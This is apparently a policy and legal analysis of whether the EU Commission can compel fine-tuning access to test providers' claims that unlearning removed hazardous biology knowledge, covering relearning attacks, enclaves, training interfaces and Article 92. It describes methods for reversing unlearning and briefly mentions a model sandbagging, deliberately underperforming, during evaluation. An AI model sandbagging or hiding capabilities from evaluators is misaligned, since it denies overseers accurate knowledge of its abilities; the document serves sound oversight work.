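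On 27 August 2026, Google announced a double-blind AI evaluation involving real secrets. AVERI, an institute for AI verification, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight commercial model, with unpublished prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, stress the value of this method for highly sensitive tests, such as those that government bodies use.

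The US standards agency NIST also plans to use OpenMined's software for AI evaluations. But the 2024 and 2026 pilots only scored a model's answers to questions, and neither involved fine-tuning.

An enclave could in principle run a relearning test, because both sides could approve a training program and training uses the same kinds of operations as answering questions. But training can need much more memory. The 2026 pilots used a type of Google Cloud machine with a single H100, an Nvidia chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A common way to train all of a model's weights takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 128 gigabytes for a model with eight billion weights. With LoRA, the same model's frozen weights need only about 16 gigabytes, plus some working space, so a LoRA attack on a small model could probably run on the hardware already tested.

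A very large model would need many chips working together. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between enclaves in a cluster could reveal information about the model, and they list this as an open research problem. They also say that nobody has worked out how such clusters would schedule large workloads and divide the costs.

Repeated approvals would also slow a test. A search like Deeb and Roger's, which tries six learning rates for each of five held-out parts, takes 30 runs. If each run needed the roughly 27 minutes of human work in the 2024 trial, approvals would take more than 13 hours. The parties could avoid this by approving one program that reads its settings from the evaluator's private data. The provider would also have to reveal enough of the model's structure for the evaluator to decide where to attach an adapter, or agree to a program that attaches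 one everywhere.

An enclave also helps contain the retrained model, which matters for work on biological weapons because a successful attack restores the model's hazardous knowledge. When the enclave shuts down, the chip destroys the temporary memory key, so neither side can keep the retrained model unless the approved code releases it. The evaluator or a third party should host the enclave, because the host can switch it off at any time and a provider could use this to end a test that was going badly.

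### When a training interface is as good as the weights

For a relearning test, a training interface can replace a copy of the weights if it meets six conditions:

1. It trains the version of the model that the provider's claim is about.
2. The provider does not screen the training text, add to it or leave any of it out, and does not block the resulting model.
3. The tester sets the batch size, learning rate and number of steps, and can train either an adapter or all the weights.
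4. The tester can score the model after any step, with output filters off and log-probabilities available.
5. The tester can make as many attempts as the budget in the claim allows, and can run the same attacks on a comparison model and on the original model from before the unlearning.
6. The provider keeps the exam questions out of its training data.

The tester can use the original model to check the exam as well as to calculate the recovered share. The original model contains the hazardous knowledge, so if the exam cannot detect that knowledge there, a low score for the unlearned model is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

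The first two conditions require the most trust. An outsider who sends instructions to a remote machine normally cannot tell whether it carried them out. A tester can make some checks by asking the model before fine-tuning and the public product the same questions and comparing their answers. The tester can also add invented facts to the training text and see whether the model learns them. If an open model of similar size learns them in 20 steps and the provider's model has not learned them after 200, something is probably weakening the training. But a provider that dropped only the biology examples would pass this check. An enclave gives better evidence because the chip's signature shows which software ran. The tester still needs some way to confirm that the enclave holds the same weights the provider uses for its customers.

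Holding the weights also lets a tester prune the model or alter its embeddings or activations, which an interface built only for training does not allow. Such an interface rules out half of the tampering attacks that Che and colleagues used, as well as the method by which Łucki and colleagues reversed RMU without training. A provider could add functions for known attacks of this kind, but a tester who invented a new one would have to ask the provider to support it before trying it.

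A tester who holds the weights can also repeat the test years later, when better attacks exist, just as someone who had stolen the weights could wait for those attacks. A tester with only a training interface can do this if the provider has kept both the interface and that version of the model, but not otherwise.

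## What access the Commission may demand

A provider that could let an outsider fine-tune its model may still refuse, particularly if it suspects that the test would prove its claim false. The AI Office would then have to rely on its legal powers under Article 92 of the AI Act and the implementing regulation on how the Commission carries out evaluations. Neither text mentions fine-tuning, so whether the AI Office can demand this access depends on how broadly their more general wording applies.

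### When the Commission may evaluate a model

Article 92(1) allows an evaluation on two grounds. The compliance ground applies to any general-purpose model, but only if the information the Commission requested under Article 91 is insufficient. The systemic-risk ground applies only to models with systemic risk and does not require an earlier request for information. On either ground, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but does not need its consent.

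A claim of unlearning could fall under either ground. Under the compliance ground, the Commission would first ask for the provider's evidence. If the provider sent only the results of prompting, the Commission could reasonably call the evidence insufficient, because prompting cannot show how the model would respond after further training. Under the systemic-risk ground, the Commission could go straight to an evaluation. The one trigger named in the article is an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, but it is introduced with the words "in particular", so the Commission does not have to wait for an alert.

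The choice of ground may matter more for older models. Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, and full enforcement against those models begins then, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. Before then, the Commission would struggle to use the compliance ground. It is less clear whether it could already use the systemic-risk ground, since that ground concerns the model's risks, not its provider's duties.

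Under Article 92(4), a request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for failing to provide access. The stated purpose could determine how much access the Commission gets. Query access may be enough to examine how a model answers questions about pathogens, but it is not enough to find out whether fine-tuning revives knowledge that the provider claims to have removed.

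Article 92(7) also allows the AI Office to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests access. The Office could use the dialogue to find out which unlearning method the provider used, whether the provider ran its own relearning tests and whether it kept the original weights. BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, asked for the dialogue to be compulsory, but the Commission kept it optional in the implementing regulation.

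### Fines for refusing access

Article 92(5) obliges a provider to comply with the Commission's "request" for access. The implementing regulation treats the request as a formal decision, which in EU law binds the company that receives it.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to give access for an evaluation. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

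A provider might let the Commission query the model but not train it, then argue that it had given access and committed no offence. The Commission would answer that its decision specified the means of access, and that access too limited for the stated evaluation does not count. But the fine is for breaches of the AI Act itself, so the Commission would have to show that Article 92 covers the access it demanded, and could not rely on the implementing regulation alone.

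The Commission also lacks a clear way to increase the pressure on a provider over time. Uuk (2026) pointed out in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that Article 101 and the draft regulation both referred to periodic penalty payments, which build up until a company complies. Neither text explained when the Commission could impose them or how large they could be, and the adopted regulation doesn't either. A provider that expects a failed test to cost it more than the fine may therefore prefer to pay the fine rather than allow the test. But it cannot wait for the case to expire, because the five-year limitation period for a continuing breach starts only when the breach ends.

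### Why source code is not enough

Article 92(3) names source code but no other part of a model's technology. The code that runs a language model sets the order of the calculations, including the number of layers, but it does not contain the weights, and running it with random weights would produce gibberish.

The Commission could in principle retrain the model from the provider's training code, but it would also need the training data and the money for a full training run. Even then, small differences in the order of the examples or in the hardware would produce different weights, so the Commission would be testing a model similar to the provider's.

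Source code reveals especially little about unlearning. Gradient ascent and RMU change a model's weights but not the code that runs it, so the original and unlearned versions can run on the same code. If the supposed unlearning were only a hidden instruction or an output filter, the code might reveal it. The training scripts might also show which method the provider used, but whether that method worked depends on the weights.

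### Whether Article 92 covers the weights

The case for including weights starts with the wording of Article 92(3), which gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". A trained model does not exist without its weights. The word "including" normally introduces an example, so the mention of source code does not make the list exhaustive. Source code is also an odd example of "technical means and tools", because an inspector examines it rather than using it to reach the model. If the category is broad enough to include source code, it can include weights too.

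Article 53(2) supports the opposite reading. It exempts some openly released models from documentation duties, and it refers expressly to a model's parameters, "including the weights", so the legislators knew the term and did not use it in Article 92. But Article 53(2) also treats the weights as part of the model, which helps the Commission.

A provider could base a better argument on Annex VII, which sets out how an independent certification body, called a notified body, assesses certain high-risk AI systems before their developers sell them. In the Act as adopted in 2024, point 4.5 gives that body access to "the training and trained models of the AI system, including its relevant parameters", but only if it makes a reasoned request, the access is necessary, and all other reasonable ways of checking the system have proved insufficient. The provider could argue that when the legislators wanted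 to open up a model's parameters, they said so and attached strict conditions.

The difference in wording can also be explained by where each provision starts. Assessments under Annex VII begin with documents and data about an AI system, so the legislators had to add the trained model separately, whereas Article 92 begins with access to the model. The provider's reading would also produce a strange result, since a certification body could examine the parameters of a face-recognition system but the Commission could not examine those of a model suspected of helping people build biological weapons. EU courts interpret a provision by its context and purpose as well as its wording, and would probably give this some weight.

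Article 74(13), a second comparison, lets national market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale, see the source code of high-risk AI systems. In the 2024 text, the authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to assess whether the system conforms to the Act. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks possible with the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

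Article 92 sets no such conditions on source code. The compliance ground has only a milder one, that the Commission must first have found the provider's information insufficient, and the systemic-risk ground has none. This makes it awkward for a provider to rely on Annex VII, because if the legislators left out "parameters" deliberately, they presumably left out the conditions in Article 74(13) deliberately too. A provider would still have some protection, since Article 78(2) allows the authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, as CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) notes.

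The reading that includes weights is more convincing, mainly because Article 92 gives access to the model itself. But this reading is inferred from general wording, and a court could disagree.

### What the implementing regulation adds

*Enforcement of AI models’ rules in preparation by EU Commission* (Bertuzzi, December 2025) reported that the Commission was preparing a single act on investigations, evaluations, confidentiality and penalties. The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026, took comments until 9 April and adopted the final version on 20 July.

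Under Article 2(1), the Commission's decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, including a time limit. The decision may also set minimum requirements for performance and speed, which would stop a provider from providing access too slow to be useful.

Paragraph 2 lists what the access may include:

- APIs
- internal access
- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure used to host the model
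- access to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model"

Access may also include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and the regulation does not limit access to those levels. The provider must ensure that access is free of "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". Paragraph 4 also requires that the Commission be able to access all elements of the model necessary for the evaluation.

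The Commission must ask for each kind of access in its decision, and the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so it cannot always demand everything on the list.

The table compares this with descriptions and quotations of the March draft from PPC Land, BSA and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

| | March 2026 draft | Adopted regulation |
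|---|---|---|
| Weights and hosting infrastructure | On the list | On the list |
| Link to the evaluation's purpose | None, according to BSA | Access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives |
| System state | "inspect and modify system state interaction with the model" | "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model" |
| Employee-level access | Last item on the list | A separate sentence, which adds that access is not limited to this level |
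| Constraints on access | No duty mentioned in these accounts | Provider must ensure that none materially impedes an appropriate evaluation |
| Speed | "timely and effective manner" | Without undue delay and within the time limit in the decision |
| Provider's logs of the Commission's access | Commission may have them disabled and removed | Commission may have them disabled |

BSA asked the Commission to drop the references to weights, employee-level access and modifying the system state. The Commission kept all three but tied the access to the purpose of the evaluation. The duty to avoid constraints appears to be new, since none of the three accounts mentions it. This change would help a relearning test most.

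### Whether the access includes fine-tuning

The Commission's power to conduct evaluations under Article 92(1) includes the choice of test, so whether it may use fine-tuning depends on whether it can obtain access that makes fine-tuning possible. A provider could object that Article 92 and Article 2 of the implementing regulation do not mention fine-tuning, while Annex XI of the Act does, in describing the documentation that providers of models with systemic risk must keep. But the two articles describe kinds of access, not kinds of test. They do not mention prompting or multiple-choice exams either, and nobody doubts that the Commission may use those.

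**Access to the weights.** Anyone with a copy of the weights, the code and enough computing power can fine-tune a model without further help from the provider. BSA accepts this too, and objected to weight access partly for that reason.

The legal basis for fine-tuning tests is less secure, because "access to model weights" does not necessarily include a copy. A provider could let inspectors read the weights on its own computers but refuse to let them run a training program. Such access would hardly be appropriate for testing a claim of removal, since reading the weights reveals almost nothing about what the model knows. But if a decision asked only for "access to model weights", the provider could still argue that read-only access was enough. The Commission could prevent this by specifying that inspectors may copy the weights and train the copies.

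**Employee-level access** is a firmer basis for requesting fine-tuning, because most unlearning is fine-tuning. A provider that says it unlearned hazardous biology by training has effectively confirmed that some employees could fine-tune the model. The Commission can ask for the same ability without asking for a copy of the weights.

PPC Land reports that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, called the employee standard inconsistent because it depends on each provider's practices. The criticism is fair in general but matters less here, because a provider that makes the claim the Commission wants to check will also be able to fine-tune the model.

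A provider's internal rules are a weak ground for refusing the Commission access. The provider might argue that no employee has the level of access the Commission wants, because employees may need a colleague's approval to start a training run and company policy may forbid training a model on hazardous material. But such rules govern how employees use their access and do not show that they lack it. The regulation also allows the Commission to ask for more access than employees have.

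The ban on constraints could support a demand for fine-tuning access, because a provider that blocks fine-tuning seems to impede the evaluation if a relearning test is the appropriate one. On its own, this argument is nearly circular, because the provider disputes that fine-tuning is appropriate. The provider could also say that the ban concerns the quality of the access the Commission requested and does not create a right to another kind.

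The regulation's ban on constraints is much more useful once the Commission has asked for training access in its decision. Commercial fine-tuning services may screen or dilute training files, or block the resulting models. A provider that did so after such a decision would be imposing the kind of constraint the regulation prohibits.

Even if the Commission cannot demand a model's weights, it may be able to demand an interface for fine-tuning the model. Article 92(3) expressly mentions APIs, and an interface through which outsiders fine-tune a hosted model is an API. BSA itself recommended controlled API access as an alternative to handing over weights, though it did not discuss whether the API should allow training.

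A provider that doesn't offer fine-tuning through an API could argue that Article 92 requires it only to open its existing APIs, not to write new software. That objection would be reasonable if the work were extensive, but much weaker if the provider's engineers already started training runs through an internal API, because the Commission could ask for an account on that system.

The power to "modify the system state" probably doesn't cover fine-tuning, although it seems at first to be the closest match. The phrase probably refers to temporary information that a system holds while it runs, such as the conversation so far, hidden instructions, settings and activations. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which normally stay fixed while somebody uses a model. The regulation also lists weights separately, which suggests that "system state" means something else.

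The Commission's revision makes the wording on system state harder to use as a basis for fine-tuning, because the adopted version refers to the state "during interaction with the model". The other official language versions have equal legal force, and the Swedish text in the Future of Life Institute's online edition uses *systemstatusen*, "the system status", which also suggests a temporary condition. BSA objected that changing a model's state is intervention, not evaluation, and might alter the behaviour of a live product. A relearning test avoids the risk to a live product by changing a separate copy, but this does not make the copy's weights part of the system state.

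The phrase much better fits attacks that change only a model's activations. Łucki and colleagues used such an attack to reverse RMU, and an inspector could rely directly on the phrase to repeat that experiment.

The legal case for fine-tuning is therefore good but would depend on how the Commission drafted its decision. If the Commission named fine-tuning, described the access that employees use for it and explained why it could not answer the question by querying the model, the decision would be hard to misread. If it asked for "access to the model" and raised fine-tuning only after the provider had opened an ordinary API, the provider would have a much better chance of refusing successfully.

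### Earlier versions and comparison models

A relearning test also needs the original model and a comparison model, but Article 92(3) covers only "the general-purpose AI model concerned", in the singular.

The Commission has an easier case for demanding the original version if the provider sold it before the unlearning, because that version was itself on the market. If the provider unlearned the knowledge before release, it could argue that the original was only a development version, which the Act excludes from its definition of a general-purpose AI model. The Future of Life Institute prints that definition beside Article 92.

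The Commission would probably answer that the two versions are stages of one model. In its July 2025 guidelines, it took the view that a model's life begins with its main training run and that the provider's later work on it is part of the same model. On that view, unlearning does not create a new model, and the exclusion no longer matters once the provider has released the result. The guidelines do not bind the courts. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also argues that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act.

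The implementing regulation gives the Commission some further support, since a copy saved before the unlearning could count as one of the "elements" of the model that the evaluation needs. The Commission may also request the same level of access as employees who can reach stored copies. The drafting history is less helpful, because Uuk had asked the Commission to state that its powers cover versions from before the provider applied its safety measures, and the adopted Article 2 does not mention them. The list in Article 2 is open, so the omission does not exclude such versions, but a provider would bring it up.

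The same arguments apply to checkpoints saved during unlearning, though a tester needs those less. If the Commission could not obtain the original model, it could still use Article 91 to ask for the provider's test results on it. But it would have to trust those results, and it could not test the original itself. Article 92 also does not oblige a provider to have kept the original.

A comparison model is harder to obtain under Article 92. If it is another of the provider's products, the Commission would need to make a separate request with its own ground and reasons, and the ground might be difficult to establish if nobody suspected a problem with that model. The ideal comparison is a version of the provider's model trained without the hazardous data. If no such version exists, the Commission would have to order the provider to train one, but the power to request access to a model does not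 include the power to have one built. The practical solution is to use a model whose weights anyone can download, which requires no legal power, although its size and training will differ from those of the provider's model.

### Whether an implementing act may name the weights

The Commission's implementing regulation refers to weights, but Article 92 of the AI Act, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted, does not. A provider could therefore argue that the Commission gave itself a power that the legislators had withheld.

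Regulation 2026/1755 is an implementing act based on Article 92(6) of the AI Act, which instructs the Commission to set out "the detailed arrangements and the conditions for the evaluations". LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) explains that an implementing act secures the uniform application of a law, while a delegated act can amend the law or add non-essential elements to it. The distinction comes from Articles 290 and 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

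The Court of Justice set out the limits on implementing acts in 2014 in *Parliament v Commission*, Case C-65/13, a dispute over a network of employment services. An implementing act must respect the general aims of the law it implements and be necessary or appropriate for applying that law. It may give further detail but may not amend or supplement the law, even on minor points. The Parliament lost because the Court found the Commission had stayed within those limits.

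In *Fenix International* (Case C-695/20, 2023), the Court was again fairly generous about how much detail implementing rules may add. The company behind OnlyFans challenged an implementing rule which presumed that online platforms sell digital services in their own name, and so owe value added tax (VAT) on the full price. The Court upheld the rule as a clarification of what the EU's VAT directive already meant.

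An earlier case, C-355/10, is more useful to a provider. In 2012, the Court annulled a Council decision on surveillance of the EU's sea borders. The decision gave border guards powers to stop people and seize ships, and the Court held that the legislature had to decide whether to allow such serious interference with fundamental rights. A provider could argue that its weights are its most valuable trade secret and that the legislature must also decide whether to compel access to them.

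The comparison is not very close. In the AI Act, the legislators themselves decided that the Commission may compel access to a model. They mentioned source code, which is also closely guarded, and set fines for failing to give access. Saying that access may extend to weights looks more like the clarification in *Fenix* than the new police powers in the border case. The first recital of the implementing regulation also presents Article 2 as a limit on the Commission, which, for legal certainty and proportionality, must specify the access it wants.

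The validity of the implementing regulation's reference to weights depends on whether Article 92(3) already covers them. If "access to the general-purpose AI model" includes the weights, the regulation only spells this out, and the Commission could have requested them without it. If Article 92(3) excludes them, the Commission could not lawfully add them by implementing regulation. CCIA Europe relied on this limit when it opposed the draft's interim measures, which allow the Commission to act against a model before opening formal proceedings, but the Commission adopted them.

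The reference to employee-level access is more open to legal challenge, because employees may be able to see other models, customers' data and internal messages, none of which is part of "the model concerned". A court could read the phrase as covering only employees' access to the model under evaluation, rather than strike it out. That access would still include fine-tuning.

No court challenge to the implementing regulation is publicly known, though there could be an unreported case. The usual deadline for a direct action, about two months and three weeks after publication, passed in mid-October 2026. The lack of a known challenge does not show that providers accept the regulation, because a company can normally challenge a general EU measure directly only if it affects the company without any further decision. Article 2 affects a provider only once the Commission adopts an access decision.

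A provider that received such a decision could ask the EU's General Court to annul it. In the same case, it could argue under Article 277 of the Treaty that Article 2 of the implementing regulation is invalid, even though the deadline for challenging the regulation directly has passed.

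## Whether a fine-tuning test is necessary and proportionate

Even if Article 92 covers fine-tuning, the Commission must justify each request for it. EU institutions must act proportionately, which partly means that they may not impose a burden when a lighter one would achieve the same aim equally well. A provider that receives an access decision will probably argue that the Commission could have learned what it needed from documents or queries. Industry groups made a general version of this argument in their April 2026 comments on the draft implementing regulation.

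### The dispute over the draft

BSA argued that access to weights gives an evaluator far more than an assessment needs, "including the ability to fine-tune and repurpose models". It said the Commission could fully achieve its aims in other ways, and suggested controlled API access with a record of what the evaluators did, tests run jointly with the provider, and secure computing environments that leave the weights in the developer's custody.

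CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, wanted the regulation to set an order of preference in which the Commission would look at documents first, then use an API, and turn to deeper access only as a last resort. It pointed out that Article 92(3) mentions APIs first and describes everything else as "further" means. This wording only weakly supports a ranking, because the article joins the two with "or" and sets no extra condition for using further means.

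Uuk, writing for the Future of Life Institute, defended the draft, arguing that testing through an API misses some systemic risks. His example was an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR, the organisation that tested it, had warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging", which is deliberate underperformance by the model. He also wanted the Commission to have access to both the version with safeguards and versions without safety mitigations, the latter to see what the model is capable of.

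The METR example is a good argument for deeper access in general but a weak one for fine-tuning. METR worried that a model might hide abilities during a test, and Uuk says METR needed to see the model's internal reasoning to detect this. Che and colleagues' experiments are more relevant to unlearning, because prompts recovered almost nothing from some models, while a short training run recovered most of what those models had lost.

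BSA treats fine-tuning as something that comes with possession of the weights, but a provider can let an evaluator fine-tune a model without handing over the weights. All three of BSA's preferred alternatives could include a fine-tuning test. An evaluator may well not need to fine-tune a model to assess, for example, how it handles election questions. But an evaluator has to fine-tune the model to test a provider's claim that fine-tuning will not revive certain knowledge.

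The table shows how the main requests on access and experts fared in the adopted regulation.

| Request | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Take weights off the list | BSA | No |
| Prefer APIs and make deeper access a last resort | CCIA Europe | No |
| Limit access to what is necessary and proportionate | BSA | Partly: access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Drop the power to disable logs | BSA, CCIA Europe | No, though the duty to "remove" logging measures has gone |
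| Let providers object to an expert | CCIA Europe | Largely: they may submit reasoned observations |
| Consult providers on how to share live data through an API | CCIA Europe | Partly: the Commission may invite proposals |
| Keep access to weights and the power to disable logs | Uuk | Yes |
| Mention versions without safety mitigations | Uuk | No |
| Match the length of an evaluation to the model's complexity and risk | Uuk | No |
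| Make experts declare their interests | Uuk | Yes, but without a duty to publish the declarations |

The Commission therefore kept nearly all of the access it had proposed, and its concessions were mostly on procedure. It wrote none of the three positions on fine-tuning into the law, so a provider and the Commission would have to argue the point again over an actual access decision.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

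BSA also argued that the regulation should follow the Code of Practice. BSA reads Measure 3.5 of the Code as allowing providers to offer API access, testing on their own premises or secure hardware environments instead of giving evaluators the weights.

Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) allows a provider to give access through an API, on its premises, on hardware that it supplies, or by publishing the weights, "as appropriate". But the measure concerns monitoring after a model's release. It also does not specify what evaluators may do through the API, so it does not exclude an API that lets them train the model.

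Appendix 3 of the Code, which BSA did not discuss, covers the main evaluations. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* asks signatories to use state-of-the-art "elicitation", meaning technical work, such as fine-tuning, that brings out the full range of what a model can do. Signatories must be at least as capable at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under assessment. If those people have the weights, prompting alone is not enough.

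The same appendix asks signatories to test their safety measures under adversarial pressure, and again names fine-tuning attacks. The more a provider relies on a measure when deciding to accept a risk, the more thoroughly it should test that measure. A provider that calls its biological risk acceptable mainly because of unlearning should therefore already have run serious relearning tests, while one that treats unlearning as a minor extra layer can do less.

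Under the appendix, evaluation teams should have, as appropriate, access to a model's activations and gradients and to the version with the fewest safety mitigations. They should also have enough computing power to repeat runs, and the appendix sets out at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Independent external evaluators should have adequate access on the same terms. The weights are not on this list, as BSA points out, but access is hardly adequate if a team cannot use it to run the tests that the appendix calls for, which in some cases include fine-tuning.

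Providers have not always let external evaluators fine-tune their models. The deepest access to OpenAI's GPT-5 that the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists for external evaluators is a query API, which included versions without safety filters and without training to be harmless. An evaluator could learn a lot about refusals from those versions, but could not fine-tune them. This evidence dates from November 2025, before the Commission could enforce the Act, and concerns one developer, but it suggests that the Commission cannot assume that an external evaluator has already tested a relearning claim.

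The Code does not limit the Commission's powers under Article 92. The Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool, and it does not bind companies that have not signed it. Meta, for example, declined to sign, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026).

The Code may still help the Commission persuade a court that a fine-tuning test is reasonable. A signatory has agreed that evaluations should match what misusers can do, and that fine-tuning attacks are one way to test a safeguard. That signatory would have trouble arguing that the same kind of test is excessive when the Commission asks for it.

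### What "strictly necessary" requires

CCIA Europe based its last-resort argument partly on Article 78(2) of the Act, which lets authorities request only strictly necessary data. This standard is stricter than the implementing regulation's "appropriate". An implementing act cannot relax the law it implements, so the Commission would be wise to write its access decision to meet the stricter standard.

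A request can be strictly necessary even if the Commission has not first made the provider go through a lighter method that cannot answer the question. Queries can show that a model still has the knowledge it was meant to lose, but they cannot confirm that the knowledge is gone. The published methods for reading activations can miss knowledge that a little training would revive. It would still make sense to start with queries, because they are easy to run and a single prompt that elicits the knowledge could make fine-tuning unnecessary.

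Article 78(2) applies to requests for data, so it is a stronger objection to copying the weights than to fine-tuning them on the provider's machines. A copy of the weights gives the regulator the whole model, whereas a relearning test can produce little more than a few hundred scores.

### Documents

Before asking for any access, the Commission can read the provider's Model Report, which signatories to the Code send to the AI Office before they put a model on the market. The report describes how the provider trained the model and how the model's versions differ, and explains why the risks are acceptable. It also sets out the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation "would no longer hold", according to the European Commission's text. If a provider relies on unlearning to limit the damage if the model is stolen, the Commission should learn that from the report.

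Documents are enough if they show that the provider does not claim that its model resists relearning. They may show that its "unlearning" is training to refuse, that its safety case depends entirely on filters and secure storage, or that its own relearning test brought the knowledge back. The Commission can take the provider's word in these cases, because the provider has no obvious reason to understate its safeguards.

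Documents are not enough to confirm that knowledge is gone from a model. A description of RMU, no matter how detailed, would not have revealed that fine-tuning on ten harmless examples could reverse most of its effect. Even records of data filtering cannot show what the filter missed.

The Commission could also avoid a test by assuming that the model still has the knowledge and asking whether the provider's other safeguards would be sufficient. If so, a fine-tuning test is hard to call strictly necessary. Otherwise, the assumption helps little, because the Commission would need evidence to fine the provider or restrict the model.

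### The provider's own fine-tuning results

A provider's relearning tests are much better evidence than its description of the method. The Commission needs nothing more if the knowledge came back in those tests, but if it did not, their value depends on how hard the provider tried to recover it.

Suppose a provider reports that it fine-tuned its model on biology papers and the WMDP-Bio score stayed at 0.28. Even if the provider is honest, the result may mean little, because another learning rate or a differently worded training text might have raised the score to 0.60. The Commission would want to see every run, including abandoned ones, and results for a comparison model and a model known to retain hidden knowledge.

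The Commission could check much of this without access to the model. The Code's definition of reproducible evaluations mentions securely giving the AI Office the evaluation data, code and elicitation techniques. The Office could use these to repeat the attack on an open model that has gone through the same kind of unlearning and see whether it works there.

Good results of this kind may be enough when unlearning is a secondary safeguard, or when an independent evaluator chose the attacks. They are not enough when the provider's main argument depends on unlearning and its own staff chose the attacks, because a provider can stop looking for a successful attack too early without intending to deceive.

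### A test that the provider runs under supervision

In the joint testing that BSA proposed, the Commission could design the attacks and watch the provider's engineers run them. The weights would stay where they were, and the provider would no longer choose the attacks.

Having the provider run the test could be enough for a short, fixed series of runs. The Commission might ask the provider to train the model on ten general biology texts at six learning rates and score it after every few steps. If the score rises from 0.30 to 0.60 while a comparison model barely improves, the claim that unlearning removed the knowledge is false, regardless of who ran the training.

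A negative result is harder to trust, because the inspectors would need to know that the engineers had loaded the right model and used all the training text. The inspectors would also have to explain each new idea to the provider before trying it, which would slow a wide search and give the provider a chance to object. And the provider would see the test questions, so the Commission could not safely reuse them.

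Supervised testing is therefore a reasonable first stage. The Commission could begin with a few well-known attacks that are likely to succeed if the provider has only suppressed the knowledge. It could then ask for more control only if those attacks fail.

### A training interface

An unrestricted training interface would let the Commission run its own search without a copy of the weights. Of the methods considered here, this is the least intrusive one that could produce convincing evidence in the provider's favour, provided the Commission can verify that the interface works as it should.

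A copy of the model would be necessary only if the Commission needed to do something the interface could not, such as prune the model or repeat the test years later, or had good reason to suspect that the interface was dropping training examples. Each reason is specific enough to state in an access decision, and none applies to every evaluation.

The provider's conduct affects what is necessary. If it offers a working training interface, it has a strong argument against handing over a copy of the model. If it refuses to allow any training, it can no longer say that a less intrusive alternative was available.

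### The risk of theft

The strongest security objection is that every additional copy of the weights gives thieves another target. BSA cites a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*, which catalogued 38 ways to attack them. Even if a provider has excellent security, thieves could steal its model from a weaker system in Brussels or from an expert's system.

According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise, the Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Until the Commission can show that these environments are at least as secure as the provider's, it is better to test on the provider's machines or in an enclave.

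BSA goes further and says that compulsory access to weights contradicts developers' duty to keep them under strict control. The Code does not support this, because its security measures target unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft, and access under a Commission decision is none of these. The measures include encrypting weights in transit and keeping a register of every device that stores them, which make sense only if authorised copies exist and are sometimes moved.

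BSA also fears that governments with weaker security or less respect for the rule of law will demand the same access. The Commission cannot prevent that, but it would set a less dangerous precedent by asking for access through an interface rather than a copy of the model.

The risk of theft is also a reason to run the test. The Code requires signatories to plan for non-state attackers, which the Future of Life Institute's text defines as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on an operation. Such a group could probably also afford a short fine-tuning run. A provider that refuses to give inspectors a copy of the model because it might be stolen therefore cannot easily dismiss a relearning attack as unrealistic.

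### Trade secrets and the experts' duties

BSA points out that the EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects weights. But the 2016 directive leaves in place other EU rules that require companies to disclose trade secrets to public authorities that need them to perform their duties. The Commission's powers can therefore cover weights that are trade secrets, as long as the Commission keeps them confidential.

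The implementing regulation requires outside experts to keep sensitive information confidential, maintain security protocols throughout their appointment, and comply with Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU's general rule on professional secrecy. Under Article 3 of the regulation, the Commission must assess an expert's security arrangements before the appointment and may end it if the expert fails to protect business secrets.

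CCIA Europe objected that one expert could evaluate several competing providers and might leak secrets from one to another. The adopted text does not forbid an expert from evaluating competitors, but the Commission must consider any earlier evaluations the expert did for it and the expert's contracts with other providers over at least the previous 12 months. CCIA Europe also asked for strict rules on deleting data. Article 3 of the regulation contains no separate deletion rule, but it applies Article 78(2) of the Act to experts. As adopted in 2024, Article 78(2) requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it.

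These duties can deter a leak or lead to punishment for one, but they cannot undo it. An expert who has only used a training interface can leak much less than one who has held the weights, so the trade-secret objection, like the security objection, is mainly an objection to where the test takes place.

### Disabled logs

The regulation allows the Commission to make a provider disable logs of the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk supports this power because a provider that can watch the tests could adapt its model to them. In a relearning test, the logs could reveal the training texts and the exam questions.

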